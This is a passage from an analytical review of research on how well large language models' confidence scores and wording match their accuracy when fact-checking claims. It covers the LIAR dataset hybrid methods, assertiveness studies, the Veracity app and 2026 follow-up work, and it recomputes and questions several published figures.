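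The weighted sum gives a second check. When one averages two forecasts, the squared error of the result can't exceed the same weighted average of their squared errors. SampleAvgDev alone had a Brier score of 0.291 and the two-step stated confidence had 0.319, so the hybrid should score no worse than

0.9 × 0.291 + 0.1 × 0.319 = 0.294

The hybrids with self-consistency and PredClassMargin also break this rule, at 0.324 and 0.316 against limits of about 0.313 and 0.312. The three methods that break it are the same three whose Brier scores got worse.

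Even the fall in ECE, from 0.139 to 0.076, is larger than one would expect. With α at 0.9, adding stated confidence can change the confidence in any verdict by at most 0.1. Unless the grouping also changed, the fall would require an average change of at least 0.063, so the two signals would have to differ by at least 0.63 on average. That is implausible because most of the stated confidence lies between 70% and 90% and SampleAvgDev alone was already fairly close to the actual accuracy.

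This pattern could arise because the hybrid experiments used different statements or rescaled the scores again, because the two measures were calculated against different outcomes, or because the table contains an error. The published figures aren't enough to tell which. Until someone recomputes them, the ECE of 0.076 is weak evidence that the hybrid is better calibrated than SampleAvgDev alone.

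### Comparison with Platt scaling

Rivera and colleagues write that all their hybrids achieved an ECE below 0.13 and outperformed the group's 2023 work on LIAR. The first claim is slightly off, since two of the six scored 0.131 and 0.133. The second is doubtful, because that work, by Pelrine and colleagues, reported an ECE of 0.059 after Platt scaling. The hybrids may well beat the 2023 paper's raw GPT-4 scores, which were poorly calibrated.

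The two figures aren't directly comparable because the 2023 figure concerns the probability that a statement is true, while the 2024 figure concerns the confidence that a verdict is right. The 2023 prompt also asked for a score without an explanation, whereas the 2024 prompt asked for an analysis first.

Platt scaling and the hybrid both need labelled examples, which the hybrid uses to choose α. The hybrid fits only one parameter, while Platt scaling fits two, so the hybrid could probably manage with fewer examples. SampleAvgDev alone needs labels only for evaluation, and its ECE of 0.139 may be the fairest measure of how well the method works without fitting to labels.

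Rescaling also puts SampleAvgDev at a disadvantage that a fitted curve could remove. A claim whose answers are all 50 gets a confidence of 0, although a guess between "true" and "false" would be right about half the time. Applying Platt scaling to the SampleAvgDev scores would show whether repeated answers add anything to a properly calibrated single score.

### One dataset and one model family

Rivera and colleagues expected their framework to improve calibration on other misinformation tasks, but they tested it only on LIAR. A weight chosen on LIAR might not suit a dataset such as LIAR-New, where most statements are false and many lack context. Tian and colleagues later reused the two-step confidence question in their web-search system, without the repeated answers.

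The models all came from OpenAI, and the results depended heavily on the version. With the same analysis-then-score prompt, accuracy fell from 66.98% for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to 57.25% for the June version. SampleAvgDev can't use replies without a number, and their share rose from 2.96% to 21.57%. With a different prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the June version reached only 58.41% accuracy and still gave no number for 20.25% of statements.

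Rivera and colleagues therefore kept the March version for their other experiments, so the calibration results don't cover the newer one. The size of the drop is uncertain, because Pelrine and colleagues had tested nearly the same prompt on the same two versions and found a much smaller drop, from 68.4% to 64.9%.

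## Late 2024 to 2026: how confident the answers sound, and later tests

People who ask a chatbot about a claim rarely see a confidence score. They see an explanation whose wording suggests how sure the model is. But a model can write "this is certainly the case" or "this might be the case" with the same underlying probability. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues measured how closely the wording of GPT-4's fact-checks matched its underlying certainty. Rabbany and Godbout advised on the paper, which was posted in November 2024 and revised in June 2025.

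### Scoring how assertive a text sounds

The group first needed a way to score assertiveness automatically. Fourteen people rated 800 texts from 0 (hesitant or non-committal) to 10 (no room for doubt). The texts came from five sources: arguments written by people and by language models, newspaper comments, Reddit debates, science writing, and explanations of LIAR statements by a small Llama model. Most raters' scores correlated with the average rating at between 0.6 and 0.8, so people broadly agreed on what sounds assertive, but far from perfectly.

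Ghafouri and colleagues then compared how well seven models predicted these ratings. The best was a version of GPT-4o they had trained on the ratings, and its mean squared error was less than half that of earlier methods.

The gain was smaller on unfamiliar kinds of text. When the group trained on four of the sources and tested on the fifth, the average error was 1.08, compared with 1.71 for an existing model built for news and science writing. GPT-4o without any training had an error of 1.26 when given a prompt like the human raters' instructions, which means much of the improvement came from using a stronger model. The trained version did worst (1.42) when the held-out source was the LIAR explanations, which are the closest of the five to a fact-checker's output. The final version had seen some of these in training, which should have helped.

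### A simpler certainty score

The paper cites Rivera and colleagues' hybrid method for measuring the model's certainty, but describes a simpler procedure. GPT-4 explains its verdict and gives a score, which Platt scaling turns into a probability. The paper's description doesn't mention asking GPT-4 for repeated answers.

This choice was sensible given the published figures. The hybrid takes twelve queries per claim, while a scaled score takes one, and the group's 2023 Platt-scaled scores already had a lower ECE than the best hybrid, though the two figures aren't directly comparable. The scaled probabilities closely match how often statements were true in a chart in the new paper. The group's later work is therefore some evidence that repeated answers were not worth the extra queries on LIAR.

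### How far wording followed certainty

On LIAR, certainty and assertiveness had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.3. The correlation would be 1 if explanations with higher certainty always sounded more assertive, and about 0 if the two were unrelated. The certainty scores were spread widely, while the assertiveness scores clustered towards the middle.

The group also checked its assertiveness scores against ordinary readers. It surveyed 467 Americans, who each rated four explanations, for 1,868 ratings in total. GPT-4 had written the original explanations, and GPT-4o had rewritten each one in two versions, one less assertive and one more assertive. The prompt for the more assertive version specified the voice of "a confident CEO addressing your company".

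| Spearman correlation | All texts | Less assertive | Original | More assertive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted assertiveness and human ratings | 0.593 | 0.048 | 0.400 | 0.372 |
| Certainty and predicted assertiveness | 0.054 | −0.017 | 0.140 | 0.197 |
| Certainty and human ratings | 0.145 | 0.080 | 0.194 | 0.219 |

Predicted assertiveness correlated fairly well with the human ratings overall, but barely with the model's certainty. Both results depend partly on the rewriting, which produced large, easily detected differences in tone and so raised the correlation with human ratings to 0.593. Among the deliberately hedged texts, the predictions had almost no relation to the human ratings.

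Rewriting the explanations also lowered the second correlation, because it changed their tone but not GPT-4's certainty about the claims. The original explanations are the fairer test, and for them the correlation was 0.140.

That figure is also imprecise. The published p-values imply about 80 original explanations, which gives a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.08 to 0.35, so the survey is compatible with both no relationship and the 0.3 found on LIAR.

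### Certainty about what?

More seriously, the paper describes certainty in two incompatible ways. The caption of a chart of the survey results calls it the model's confidence in its own classification. An appendix defines it as the predicted probability that a statement is true, so a confident "false" counts as very low certainty.

The examples in the paper fit the second definition. One explanation, about a claim that insured Floridians pay $2,000 per hospital stay to cover the uninsured, has a certainty of 0.03 and an assertiveness of 0.68. If 0.03 were the chance that a true-or-false verdict was right, the opposite verdict would be right 97% of the time. The score makes much more sense as a 3% chance that the claim is true. On that reading, firm language would be appropriate because the model rated the claim as almost certainly false, but the paper presents the explanation as overly assertive.

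The paper doesn't settle which definition the correlations use. If they use the probability of truth, a model whose wording matched its confidence perfectly could still get a correlation of zero, as in this invented example:

| Model's view of the claim | Probability true | Confidence in verdict | Assertiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly false | 0.02 | 0.98 | 9 |
| Probably false | 0.25 | 0.75 | 6 |
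| No idea | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3 |
| Probably true | 0.75 | 0.75 | 6 |
| Almost certainly true | 0.98 | 0.98 | 9 |

Assertiveness has a Spearman correlation of 1 with confidence here, and of 0 with the probability of truth. The 0.3 on LIAR would then show only that explanations sounded somewhat more assertive when the model gave the claim a higher probability of being true. It would be weak evidence about whether the wording matched the model's confidence.

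The paper's claim that GPT-4 is "significantly over-assertive" at low certainty would be weakened most, because many of the low-certainty cases would be confident "false" verdicts. For true-or-false verdicts, this is easy to fix by replacing each probability p with the larger of p and 1 − p and recomputing the correlations. The gap between wording and confidence may well remain, but the published numbers are not good evidence of its size.

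Ghafouri and colleagues also acknowledge that a correlation measures only whether assertiveness rises with certainty, so a model could do well on it and still sound too sure of everything. They acknowledge, too, that they did not test whether assertive wording changes what readers believe. Their survey asked people how assertive an explanation was, and someone can find a text assertive without being persuaded by it.

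### Veracity, the public app

The group also built an open-source app that does show people a number, described in *Veracity* (Curtis, Puelma Touzel and colleagues, 2025). A user types or pastes in a claim, much as in a messaging app. A language model decides whether to search the web, reads any results, and gives the claim a reliability score from 0% (completely unreliable or false) to 100% (completely reliable or true). The user also gets an explanation and a list of the sources with credibility ratings. The app recommends sharing the claim only when the score is above 60%.

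The reliability score measures truthfulness, so a score of 50% is ambiguous. The list of sources helps because users can at least see whether the app found any evidence.

Curtis and colleagues report no test of the score's accuracy or calibration. This matters most near the 60% threshold. Even with perfect calibration, about 39% of the claims that scored 61% would be false, and the app would still recommend sharing them. The share would be higher if the scores were skewed towards "true", as GPT-4's were on LIAR in 2023, though that result may not apply to the app, which uses web search. The threshold also has no clear meaning for opinions and predictions, which made up about a fifth of the claims in the group's 2026 study of users' requests.

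Users can rate each analysis from one to five stars and add comments. This feedback could help the developers improve the app, but it can't replace a calibration test, because people who submit a claim often don't know whether it is true. Such a test would need claims with independent verdicts.

### Probability and consistency together

Several papers from outside the group are relevant to the ideas behind the 2024 hybrid. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) also combined two signals, but neither was stated confidence.

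The first signal, certainty, is usually the gap between the probabilities that the model assigns to "true" and "false" as its verdict. For the second, consistency, the model writes some explanations assuming the claim is true and others assuming it is false. A separate language model scores how strongly the two sets contradict each other, and less contradiction means higher consistency. For the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model that has learned the answer should write that the capital is Canberra under either assumption, while a model that has not learned it well is more likely to follow whichever assumption it is given.

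Wang and colleagues compared the combined score with stated confidence on three sets of claims, covering science, general knowledge and questions that require linking several facts. They used five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The combined score had a lower ECE than stated confidence in all 15 pairings of model and dataset. Averaging their results over the 15 pairings gives:

| Confidence score | Average ECE | Pairings with the lowest ECE |
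|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.339 | 0 |
| Certainty alone | 0.321 | 1 |
| Consistency alone | 0.231 | 9 |
| Certainty and consistency combined | 0.230 | 5 |

Consistency alone did about as well as the combination on average and had the lowest ECE more often, so the paper's figures don't support its claim that the combination is best in nearly all settings. The 2024 results raised a similar doubt about combining signals, because the recommended hybrid gave 90% of the weight to one of them.

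The results support the 2024 paper's argument against trusting stated confidence and suggest a better way to look for instability. GPT-4 rarely reversed its verdict on LIAR when the group simply repeated the question. Asking a model to argue both sides tests its answer harder and may reveal instability that repetition misses. But it takes extra queries, and the certainty signal needs token probabilities, which the 2024 method was designed to work without.

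An average ECE of 0.23 is still high, and Wang and colleagues did not compare their score with a Platt-scaled one. Platt scaling might have removed much of the error from stated confidence, but it could not have improved how well stated confidence ranks right verdicts above wrong ones. The combined score ranked them better than stated confidence did, except with GPT-4o on the science claims, so the new signals probably contain information that the stated number lacks.

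### Training a model to state its own consistency

Sampling takes a lot of compute because the model must answer each user's question several times. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried to do the sampling only once, during training. The model was Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, which initially gave near-maximum confidence to 97.7% of its answers to trivia questions. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, barely better than chance.

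Cacioli had the model answer each of 2,000 questions ten times and counted the correct answers. He then trained it to give an answer followed by a confidence based on that count, from 5% for none correct to 95% for all ten.

He had registered his plan in advance, and the planned version failed. To avoid teaching the model wrong answers, it used only the 1,107 questions on which the model's most common answer was right. Nearly all of those examples had high confidence as the target, so the model learned to express high confidence about everything. AUROC fell to 0.509 and accuracy dropped from 57.2% to 49.6%.

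Cacioli then trained on all 2,000 questions, which was not in the plan. AUROC on new trivia questions rose to 0.774. As a check, he also trained with the confidence targets shuffled among the questions, and AUROC stayed at 0.501, so the improvement came from matching each question with its own target. On multiple-choice exam questions, a type absent from the training data, AUROC was only 0.616. Accuracy on the trivia questions again fell to about 50%.

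The retrained model gave almost every answer a confidence of 5% or 95%. Of the answers at 95%, 77.1% were right, and of those at 5%, 22.3% were right. Cacioli did not calculate ECE, but these figures imply about 0.18. The model had learned to separate right answers from wrong ones, but its confidence levels were too extreme, since relabelling them as 22% and 77% would remove nearly all of that error on these questions.

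This hints that a single query could eventually provide some of the information that the 2024 approach gets from ten. It would not help with closed models unless the provider allowed this kind of training. Despite the paper's title, Cacioli's method relies on more than consistency. Its targets are based on the number of correct answers, which requires an answer key, whereas the self-consistency score of Rivera and colleagues measures only agreement. The model got 729 of the 2,000 questions wrong all ten times. If it repeated the same wrong answer on some of these, an agreement score would have indicated high confidence where Cacioli's target was 5%.

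### Hedging the doubtful answers

If a model's wording doesn't match its confidence, one remedy is to rewrite its least confident answers to sound unsure. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested whether this makes errors easier to spot. They ranked answers by confidence, rewrote the lowest-ranked ones to express doubt without changing the information or the conclusion, and varied the share rewritten from none to all. They repeated this with three measures of confidence: stated confidence, the probabilities of the words in the response, and the probability that the model assigned to "true" when asked whether its answer was correct.

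Raters then judged whether each answer was right. The score gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, and to cases that were easy and hard to judge without the explanation. Accepting every answer therefore gives a score of 0.5, the same as chance.

Hedging hardly helped, with gains typically below 0.02. In most settings, the best policy was to hedge every answer or none. If the confidence measures had identified the errors well, hedging only the least confident answers should have worked best. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models often fail to detect their own errors.

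The raters in this test were three language models, so it doesn't directly show how people respond to hedging. The researchers compared the model raters with 19 undergraduates on 40 maths problems and found moderate agreement. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the explanation. The sample is small, and people judging a political claim may rely on tone much more than students checking algebra.

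The result still weakens the practical case for matching wording to confidence, because a model that hedges only when its confidence is low will mislead readers if its confidence is high on wrong answers. Matching wording to confidence would first require better confidence scores, and the study did not test the 2024 hybrid or any other score based on repeated answers.

It also tested a method in which a model compared an explanation with several alternative responses to the same question, then rewrote the explanation to point out where they disagreed. This raised the score by 0.024 to 0.083 on maths problems, but on factual questions the change ranged from a loss of 0.069 to a gain of 0.036. Comparing responses often exposes a wrong step in a calculation, but it can miss a false belief that the model repeats every time.

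On factual questions, the raters' score rose by 0.026 to 0.086 when a stronger model checked each statement in the explanation and marked the doubtful ones. Users can do some of the same checking with Veracity's explanations and source lists, but they have to work out for themselves which statements the sources support.
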